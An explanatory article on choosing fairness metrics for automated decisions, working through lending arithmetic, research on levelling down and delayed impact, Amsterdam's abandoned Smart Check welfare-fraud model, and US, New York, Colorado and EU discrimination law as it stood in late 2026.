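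| | Original system | 560 in each group | 440 in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved in A | 480 | 480 | 377 |
| Good borrowers approved in B | 320 | 337 | 320 |
| Loans that default | 200 | 303 | 183 |
| Correct decisions out of 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,514 | 1,514 |

Both options bring the gap to zero and make the same number of correct decisions, so a procedure that looks for the most accurate system with equal selection rates ranks them equally. But the first gives loans to 120 more people in B, 103 of whom default, while the second denies loans to 120 more people in A, 103 of whom would have repaid, and changes nothing for B. A lender that worries mainly about defaults will choose the second.

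Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, trace levelling down to researchers' usual goal of shrinking the gap between groups while keeping as much accuracy as possible. That goal does not distinguish between helping one group and harming the other. They tested methods from the toolkits Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 and concluded that many current methods make every group worse off or pull the better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. They also object that researchers rarely measure or report who loses, and so cannot argue that the loss is justified.

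Cancer screening is one of their examples. If software detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, a hospital could satisfy equal opportunity by missing 20 more cancers in every 100 in the first group, without making any patient in the second group healthier.

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rate constraints, which require the system to reach a certain level for every group, such as detecting at least 85% of cancers. The hospital then has to detect more cancers in the second group, perhaps by lowering its threshold and accepting more false alarms, or by collecting better data, because doing worse for the first group would not help it meet the minimum.

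This seems a clear improvement where the rate measures something good for people. It works less well with selection rates in lending. A minimum approval rate of 56% would push this lender towards the middle column of the table, with its 103 extra defaults. Someone also has to choose the minimum, and a system can meet it and still leave a large gap between groups.

Levelling down is also harder to condemn when places are limited. If an employer can interview only 50 people, every qualified man it overlooks leaves a place for somebody else, whereas nobody benefits in this way when a hospital misses a tumour. Weerts and colleagues accept that a member of a historically marginalised group might benefit from the freed place.

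### Why the number can improve without the fairness

Weerts and colleagues argue more broadly that fairness metrics are particularly vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. A developer chooses a metric because of beliefs about why the groups differ and what people are owed, but the method that enforces the metric targets only its value. The same adjustment can therefore be right or wrong depending on facts the method doesn't use.

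In one example, a firm trains a hiring model on staff appraisals in which prejudice has lowered the scores of everyone in one group by about the same amount. If the firm lowers that group's threshold by this amount, it corrects the existing double standard and treats equally good candidates equally.

Suppose a model decides who gets preventive treatment for a deadly disease, and the treatment has severe side effects. Two groups are equally likely to have the disease, but in one group it often causes no symptoms, so doctors and software miss it more often. Equal selection rates would require the hospital to treat more people in that group without any evidence about which of them are ill. This would satisfy the metric, but many of the extra patients would suffer the side effects without having the disease.

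In another version, one group really does have more of the disease, because its members live in areas where they can't buy affordable, nutritious food. The difference is unjust, but requiring equal selection rates to address it would mean treating fewer people in the sicker group.

If the model is less accurate for one group, changing its thresholds only trades one kind of mistake for another. Equalised odds then requires worse decisions about the other group, as in the lending example, where some decisions were randomly reversed.

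These cases are invented, and most concern Hardt and colleagues' threshold method. They show that enforcement can fail, but not how often. Reweighting and constrained training change the model itself, so they can sometimes correct a pattern it should never have learned. Still, all the examples give developers the same reason to find out what caused a gap before closing it.

### What a loan does to the borrower

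A loan can also harm a borrower who defaults, because her damaged credit record makes the next loan harder to get. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues modelled this effect to see whether fairness constraints leave a disadvantaged group better off afterwards.

In their model, an approved applicant's credit score rises if she repays and falls if she defaults. People who are refused keep the score they have. In simulations with US credit scores, the researchers used a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150. An applicant whose chance of repaying is *p* can then expect her score to change by

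75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150

This is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. Below that, a loan damages her record on average.

A lender usually requires a higher chance of repayment than this, because a default costs it far more than it earns from a repaid loan. Suppose it approves people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Applicants between 67% and 80% would on average gain from a loan, but the lender refuses them. If a fairness constraint makes the lender approve more people in group B, it will start with those in this range. If it has to approve many more, it will also lend to people whom a loan is likely to harm.

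Suppose that group B has 200 applicants with a 90% chance of repaying, 200 with 70%, 200 with 40% and 400 with 10%, and that the lender approves the strongest first. The average change across all 1,000 people is:

| Share of group B approved | Weakest applicants approved | Average change in group B's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no constraint) | 90% chance of repaying | +10.5 points |
| 40% | 70% chance | +12 points |
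| 60% | 40% chance | 0 points |
| 70% | 10% chance | −12.75 points |

If the lender approves 40% of group A and has to match that rate in group B, the constraint helps B. At 60%, matching the rate cancels out all of B's gain, and at 70%, B ends up worse off than if nobody had received a loan. The metric is zero in all three cases. Which one occurs depends on how strong group A's applicants are, not on what is good for group B.

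Different metrics also lead to different approval rates. Suppose the lender approves 50% of group A, including 75% of its good borrowers, and doesn't change those decisions. Matching A's selection rate means approving 500 people in B, which lowers B's average gain to 6 points. Matching A's true positive rate means approving only about 425, and B's average gain is 10.5 points, the same as with no constraint. Neither constraint is always better. Liu, Dean and colleagues found that equal opportunity, which matches true positive rates, can also make a lender approve too few people.

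They also found that the case for a fairness constraint is stronger where the data are biased against a group. If credit scores understate how reliably group B's members repay, some applicants who appear to have a 40% chance of repaying really have a much higher one. A lender can then approve more of B before loans start to do harm.

The model is deliberately simple. It covers one round of lending and judges a loan only by its effect on the borrower's score. A loan for a car or a course may help a borrower even if it lowers their score, and a high interest rate may leave a borrower worse off even if they repay the loan.

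Later researchers extended the analysis to many rounds. Alexander D'Amour, Hansa Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Is Not Static*, simulated repeated decisions about loans, college admissions and where to send inspectors, and showed that the result of one round can be a poor guide to the long run. Xueru Zhang, Ruibo Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, studied where such a process eventually settles and found that the same constraint can narrow or widen the gap between groups. The outcome depends partly on whether being approved makes people more or less likely to qualify next time. For example, a loan may help someone build a business, or it may leave them with less reason to be careful. A lender would have to follow its borrowers for years to learn which effect is stronger.

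### Amsterdam's choice of metric

Most of this evidence comes from theory or simulation. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, notes that independent evaluations of public systems in real use are comparatively rare. One of the fullest records of a government tuning a system to a metric comes from Amsterdam, which tried to build a fair detector of suspicious welfare applications. The city gave journalists its code and documents. European privacy law prevented it from sharing data on individuals, so the journalists wrote tests and city staff ran them on the real records, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes.

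When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, sometimes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing a system, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share that found real problems, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

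Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Staff could see how each fact affected a score. Applicants who scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the case deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision.

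The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) tells the city's developers to work out who might be harmed and how before they select a metric. For Smart Check, the harm was investigating someone who had done nothing wrong. The city wanted to spread this burden evenly, so it decided to equalise the false positive share, which is the share of a whole group that the system wrongly flags. It rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, on the grounds that this measures how efficient the predictions are, not how they affect vulnerable groups.

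That choice made a difference to how the first model looked. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Which group fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (selection rate) | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
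| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

The first three metrics show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth shows a bias against Dutch applicants. The city's reason for rejecting the fourth is sound, because an innocent applicant cares about the chance of being investigated, not about how many other flags were correct.

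The same objection applies to the city's chosen metric, false positive share, which is a group's false positive rate multiplied by the share of its members who have done nothing wrong. The figures above imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were recorded as worth investigating. A smaller share of the non-Dutch group could therefore be wrongly flagged, which made the gap look smaller. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch ones were 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones, but the difference on the city's metric was about 30%. If investigators had been too ready to find fault with non-Dutch applicants in the past, the metric would have hidden some of the harm.

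### Removing one bias

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias to the model, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the process it was meant to replace.

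The developers responded by reweighting the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved it. They didn't try to correct any other bias.

This made the city's metric, the false positive share, almost equal for Western and non-Western nationalities. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look. The city stated in its register entry that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

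Other gaps grew after the reweighting. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong had already been more likely to be flagged than other applicants, and that gap widened too. The city didn't notice the change for parents because it had not compared them with other people.

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and some other inputs, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that screening everybody was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected to the whole project. He warned that a correction for migrants as a whole could still leave migrant women, or those in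 particular postcodes, worse off.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. This time the results had consequences for the applicants.

The bias reversed, so the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also failed at its main task. The city had wanted fewer investigations but got more, and the share that found a problem was about the same as when caseworkers did the screening.

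Some of the team wanted another 12 months to improve the system, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such a large bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

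Caseworkers took over the screening again, although the city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

### What went wrong, and how much of it was the metric

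Several things went wrong at once with Smart Check, and only some of them had to do with the choice of metric. The record therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one people often draw from it, that a fair algorithm is impossible.

The city accepted a growing gap in false discovery rates because of what it chose to equalise, and it overlooked parents because of which groups it chose to compare. Neither choice explains the reversal in the pilot, where the model failed on the metric the city had selected. Any other metric that the developers had equalised on the old data could have failed in the same way.

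The threshold is the clearest reason the model flagged too many people. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A model trained on the first group will overestimate risk in the second. If half of the training cases and 7% of new applicants deserved investigation, and the model otherwise worked equally well on both, a score of 0.56 would mean a real probability of only about 9%. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93 to flag only people who were more likely than not to have a problem. Lighthouse Reports agrees that a higher threshold would easily have fixed the excess flagging, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

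The change of population could also have upset the balance between groups, though not simply because more of the new applicants had done nothing wrong. Suppose the reweighted model wrongly flagged 15% of both groups in test data where 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong. Its false positive rates, the shares of those innocent applicants it flagged, would have been about 28% and 37%. If 95% of new applicants in each group had done nothing wrong and those rates stayed the same, the model would have wrongly flagged about 27% of Dutch and 35% of non-Dutch applicants, and the old bias would have returned. In the pilot the opposite happened, so the false positive rates must have changed too. Perhaps new applicants differed from the people the city used to investigate, and a correction designed for the old cases was too strong for the new ones.

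The labels were unreliable as well. The city admitted that its staff's judgements about which applications deserved investigation were open to subjective interpretation. These judgements provided the labels in the training data and determined which flags counted as wrong in the pilot. If the pilot's reviewers applied a different standard from earlier staff, the measured bias could have changed even if the model behaved the same way. The pilot's bias against women and Dutch nationals matches the caseworkers' earlier bias, but nobody has shown that one caused the other.

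Chance may also have played a part. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the *z* test described earlier gives about 1.4, which is not significant. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the result would be about 2.1, which is significant.

A longer trial without consequences for applicants could have separated some of these causes. The city could have raised the threshold, had two reviewers judge each case independently, and checked whether the reversal persisted. As with the pymetrics hiring models, the developers had equalised a metric on one set of people and then used the system on another.

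### Whether improving one metric must worsen another

Lighthouse Reports wrongly concludes from the case that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another, and that this is mathematically guaranteed when groups differ in how often they deserve investigation. The impossibility theorems show only that an imperfect system can't bring certain gaps to zero together when these base rates differ, not that every reduction in one gap widens another.

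The investigators' own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had taken its first model and cancelled 40% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch, first model | Non-Dutch, after cancelling 40% of flags | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | 31.8% | 18.5 points | 2.8 points |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 26.3% | 18.0 points | 0.5 points |
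| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 10.6% | 4.0 points | 3.1 points |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |

Cancelling flags at random shrinks three of the gaps without better data or a better model. The fourth stays the same because random cancellation removes correct and incorrect flags in equal proportion. The city would have had good reasons not to cancel flags this way, since it would have missed more of the applications that deserved investigation and treated people differently by nationality. More accurate predictions could have shrunk all four gaps.

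Trade-offs become unavoidable only when a system is close to the best combination its predictions allow, and Smart Check's first model was far from it. The gap in false discovery rates widened because of the particular correction the city applied, and the city could have looked for one that didn't widen it.

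## What discrimination law requires of the choice

Amsterdam's developers could choose the false positive share because no law required a particular metric. Most developers have the same freedom, because discrimination law in the United States and the European Union doesn't specify a fairness metric. New York City's hiring audit law is a rare exception. Discrimination law still affects the choice, because American claims usually start from selection rates, and rules against direct discrimination forbid some of the easiest ways to close a gap between groups.

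### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

The US Supreme Court first accepted a claim of disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to doing the job well, and the requirements had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees.

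In 1991 Congress wrote the procedure into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. The Justice Department describes its three steps in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
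3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

The statute doesn't say how to measure the impact. In hiring, credit and housing, people typically measure it as a difference in selection rates, according to *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025). Accuracy matters at the second step, when the employer has to defend the software.

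The first step requires a challenger to tie a gap in a company's workforce to a specific practice. In a 1989 case, workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that the cannery jobs went mostly to non-white workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones, but the Supreme Court required them to identify the practice that caused the difference. Someone who challenges hiring software therefore needs selection rates for the software itself, separate from the effects of advertising or interviews.

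### Which of two equally good models discriminates less

The third step matters more for software than for older selection methods because developers can easily produce alternatives. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that there are often many equally accurate ways to select people, some with more disparate impact than others. Lawyers and researchers use the term "less discriminatory algorithm" for a model that does the job equally well with less disparate impact. A firm can be liable if somebody else finds one, as *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) points out, so it has a reason to look first.

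But the metric determines which model is less discriminatory. The first section compared the loan system with a rival that approves 500 people in each group:

| | Original system | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in A and in B | 560 and 440 | 500 and 500 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Gap in selection rates | 12 points | 0 points |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0 points | 12.5 points |
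| Gap in predictive parity | 13 points | 20 points |

The two models make the same number of loans and have the same number of defaults, so the lender earns the same from either if all loans are alike. The rival is the less discriminatory alternative when judged by selection rates, but the original is when judged by either of the other two metrics. A claimant from group B would normally cite selection rates and argue for the rival, which approves 60 more people in B, 30 of whom would repay. A good borrower in group A could reply that the rival lowers her chance of approval from 80% to 75%.

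Lenders also have to decide how much accuracy they can give up before an alternative stops being equally effective. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study, found that many participants' firms search for alternatives after a model fails their tests. A few participants described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% to 2% of the best. The firms set these rules themselves. Participants said that regulators had given no concrete guidance on metrics, and one thought any reasonable test would do.

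Accepting a small loss of accuracy can raise a model's impact ratio above four-fifths. Suppose a third model makes the same decisions as the original loan system, except that it approves 28 more people in group B, four of whom would repay. Its accuracy is 79% instead of 80%, and its impact ratio is 0.84 instead of 0.79. But at the earlier figures of $100 earned on a repaid loan and $900 lost on a default, the change costs the lender $21,200. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* recounts that the US housing department has said an alternative doesn't fail simply because it costs somewhat more. The Office of Legal Counsel, by contrast, wants claimants in employment cases to produce evidence that the alternative would be equally effective.

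Sceptics also worry that a search might never end, because one more attempt could always find a slightly better model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* provides statistical tools to estimate the value of searching. A firm could use that estimate to justify stopping, but only for the metric it searched on.

### A search among mortgage models

Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, tried a simple search on real data. Firms usually search among many versions of one type of model, which takes computing power and expertise. The researchers, most of whom worked at the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, instead compared five common types of model on US mortgage applications from 2021. These are some of the gaps between White and Black applicants, in percentage points:

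| Type of model | Equal opportunity | False positive rates | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (copies the decisions on the five most similar applications) | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Logistic regression (weighs and adds up the inputs) | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| Decision tree (asks a series of yes-or-no questions) | 11 | 17 | 14 |
| Naive Bayes (treats each input as separate evidence) | 14 | 5 | 18 |
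| Random forest (combines many decision trees) | 24 | 43 | 3 |

The random forest has by far the largest gap in equal opportunity and by far the smallest in predictive parity, and nearest neighbours is the reverse. When the researchers compared White applicants with all people of colour, the two models were again at opposite ends on predictive parity and far apart on equal opportunity. A lender that replaced its random forest with nearest neighbours could therefore report that it had found a less discriminatory algorithm or a more discriminatory one, depending on the metric.

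The study is better evidence that metrics can conflict than that either model is fair. The data didn't include defaults, so Samad and colleagues used loan denials as the label and assumed that everyone denied a loan would have defaulted. If lenders had wrongly denied Black applicants, the models would learn to do the same and the error rates would count those denials as correct. The models also differed in accuracy, with the random forest having the highest median, at just over 67%. The researchers treat denial as the positive outcome but describe equal opportunity as protecting creditworthy applicants, so it isn't clear which type of error that column measures.

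They also compared denial rates directly, by imagining a lender that approves the safest-looking loans until it has lent $1 billion. The random forest without race as an input had the highest expected loan value but a higher denial rate for Black applicants than the other models. Naive Bayes with race as an input denied the fewest Black applicants, but an American lender couldn't simply adopt it, because credit law forbids lenders from using race to judge creditworthiness.

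### Why separate thresholds may be unlawful

A lender could close the gap in the loan example by setting a lower threshold for group B, but that is disparate treatment on its face. The 1991 statute that contains the three steps also explicitly forbids employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Employers can also break discrimination law without using separate thresholds. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for believing that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The judgment still allows an employer to consider, before giving a test,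 how to design it to be fair to people of every race.

That distinction suggests that comparing candidate models before release and then applying one to everybody resembles designing a test, while changing decisions after seeing which groups passed resembles what New Haven did. Reweighting the data and constraining the training are closer to design, because the finished model doesn't need anyone's group as an input, but courts have had little opportunity to rule on either method.

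The Office of Legal Counsel now takes a stricter view, arguing that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. Read literally, this would cover an employer that chose a model because it selected more Black applicants than an equally accurate one. That is hard to reconcile with the third step of the disparate-impact test, which the office retains and which makes an employer liable for refusing such an alternative.

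Credit law once made a clearer exception by letting lenders use race or sex to decide who was eligible for special-purpose credit programmes, which serve groups that would otherwise struggle to borrow. According to Cooley, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex in this way.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Its stated aim is to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

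The Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 9 June 2026 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's hiring guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. The office objects that the guidelines allow liability for disproportionate effects alone and so push employers towards race-based decisions. It would let employers defend a practice by showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose, so a hiring model with a large gap in selection rates would be lawful as long as it had some plausible connection to the job. According to the National Law Review, the commission planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing its interpretation of the guidelines, with effect from January 2027.

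For credit, the consumer finance bureau's rule, in force since 21 July 2026, removed the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, which had been in its regulation since 1977. Two lawsuits challenge the rule:

- The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, and the written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.
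- The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced for the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), whose lawyers represent them.

The cases depend on the wording of the credit statute. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits their purpose. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the credit statute lacks the usual language about consequences, and the court's conservative majority may well side with the bureau. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, that Congress modelled it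 on *Griggs*, and that Congress amended it several times without rejecting the effects test. The statute's history favours the challengers, but the present court gives more weight to wording.

Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, joined the other agencies in August 2026. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* ends such claims by the FTC in every context, though the agency will still pursue intentional discrimination in credit. The FTC also agreed to modify obligations it had imposed in past cases on two car dealers, Napleton and Passport, and on a person formerly associated with a third.

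In the part of its case about measurement, the FTC argues that a gap may come from differences that exist outside the firm, and that nearly every policy has a disparate impact on somebody. It also calls several statistical methods suspect, including the four-fifths rule and Fisher's exact test. The first argument is a good reason not to treat a gap as proof of discrimination, as the infra-marginality example showed. But a gap alone isn't enough to win a disparate-impact claim, because the claimant has to show what caused it and the firm can then justify the practice.

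The FTC's criticism of estimated race data is more convincing. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so regulators and lenders often infer it from surnames and addresses. These estimates can be wrong, especially for minorities. But without them or some better source, nobody can calculate an impact ratio for a credit card or a car loan, and a real gap would go unnoticed.

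### What American claimants can still use

Agencies can stop enforcing a law, but they can't repeal a statute. The justice department's opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. This was the position in December 2026:

| Decision | Federal agencies | What remains |
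|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Justice Department rejects the existing guidelines | The three steps in Title VII, private lawsuits and state law |
| Mortgages and housing | Housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact rule | The Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court read in 2015 as covering disparate impact, and state law |
| Other credit | Consumer finance bureau and FTC deny that disparate-impact claims exist | State law, and federal claims if a court rejects the bureau's reading |

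State laws vary considerably. The NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and Maryland strengthened its housing law in May 2026. Massachusetts's settlement over college default rates had already shown that a state can act on its own to pursue a lender over its model. A national lender that stopped measuring selection rates because of the federal changes would take a considerable risk.

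Claims of intentional discrimination remain available everywhere, and other evidence matters more for those claims. Under the new credit rule, for example, whether a proxy is lawful depends on the lender's intention, and a gap in selection rates is weak evidence of intention. Emails about why a developer chose an input could be stronger evidence, as could a test in which changing only the applicant's name changes the decision. A lender that relied on name tests alone could still miss proxies such as the neighbourhood scores described earlier.

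### New York City's impact ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, comes closest to choosing a metric for developers. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city that it is using the tool.

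Under the city's rules, the auditor of a tool that accepts or rejects people calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the overall median.

Equal scoring rates can hide a gap at the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The published audit would show an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, women are selected at 0.43 times the men's rate.

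The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a claimant could cite the figure in a claim under other laws. Because the audit includes no error rates, it doesn't show whether the tool can identify good candidates in any group.

Few employers seem to have published anything. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement or outweigh it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so outsiders can't tell which employers are exempt and which are ignoring the law. Employers with poor results may also have chosen not to publish, which would make the published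 ratios better than the typical employer's.

Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. A law that prescribes a metric precisely can still produce little information if it lets firms decide whether they are covered and relies on complaints from candidates who don't know that a tool assessed them.

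### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado's 2024 law on artificial intelligence was broader and set no formula. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact. The legislature postponed the law and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

The replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027, still requires organisations to tell people when they use an automated system in an important decision, explain an unfavourable result, and let people correct wrong data and ask for human review. It drops the duty of care and the requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments. Developers therefore have no duty under this law to measure gaps between groups, although Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply to the decisions. The remaining rights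 can help someone correct a mistake in her file, but she can't tell from her file alone whether the system refuses her group more often.

### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

A claim of indirect discrimination in the EU requires a "particular disadvantage", but European law sets no numerical threshold for this. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected people from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In the relevant year, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The court thought these figures did not, on their face, show a large enough difference, but said a smaller gap could count if it persisted over a long period.

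The impact ratio there was 0.89, which would also pass the four-fifths rule. But women were 1.4 times as likely as men to be excluded. The court set no fixed cut-off for either figure, so a developer can't treat any particular ratio as safe.

To justify a practice, an organisation has to show, among other things, that the practice is necessary. A practice isn't necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the aim equally well. This resembles the third step of an American claim, but the organisation has the burden of proof once the claimant has presented enough evidence to presume discrimination. A European lender therefore has a stronger reason than an American one to keep records of the alternative models it considered and the metrics it used to compare them. No court has adopted Wachter and colleagues' division between bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics as a legal test.

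European law also restricts separate thresholds. Countries may adopt positive action, meaning measures that compensate for a group's disadvantages. But in *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because employers also had to consider whether something specific to an individual man justified choosing him instead. Software that lowered the threshold for everyone in a group would not make that individual assessment.

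### The AI Act and its bias standard

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Providers must examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act doesn't say which metric to use or how large a gap is acceptable, but it requires providers to record the metrics they used to test for potentially discriminatory impacts, so a regulator can ask about the choice.

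The Act also removes one obstacle to measuring bias by allowing providers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when other data would not be enough to detect and correct it.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Discrimination law applies to all of these systems in the meantime.

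Much of the detail will come from technical standards. At the European Commission's request, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC is drafting one on managing bias, prEN 18283. National standards bodies send the experts who write it and then vote on the text. The Commission then decides whether to publish a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. If it does, regulators will presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them.

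A standard can usefully specify how developers should calculate metrics, which groups they should compare and what they should record. If it also favoured particular metrics or set acceptable gaps, the standards body would be deciding which inequalities a provider may leave in place. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies would have to make such value judgements with little participation from the people affected. Groups that represent benefit claimants or rejected job applicants are less able than companies to pay for experts to attend years of technical meetings.

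The presumption applies only to the AI Act. Even if a provider followed the finished standard fully, its customer could still lose a discrimination case, because a court would ask whether the system put a group at a particular disadvantage and whether that was necessary.

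## How developers choose a metric and how the choice can be tested

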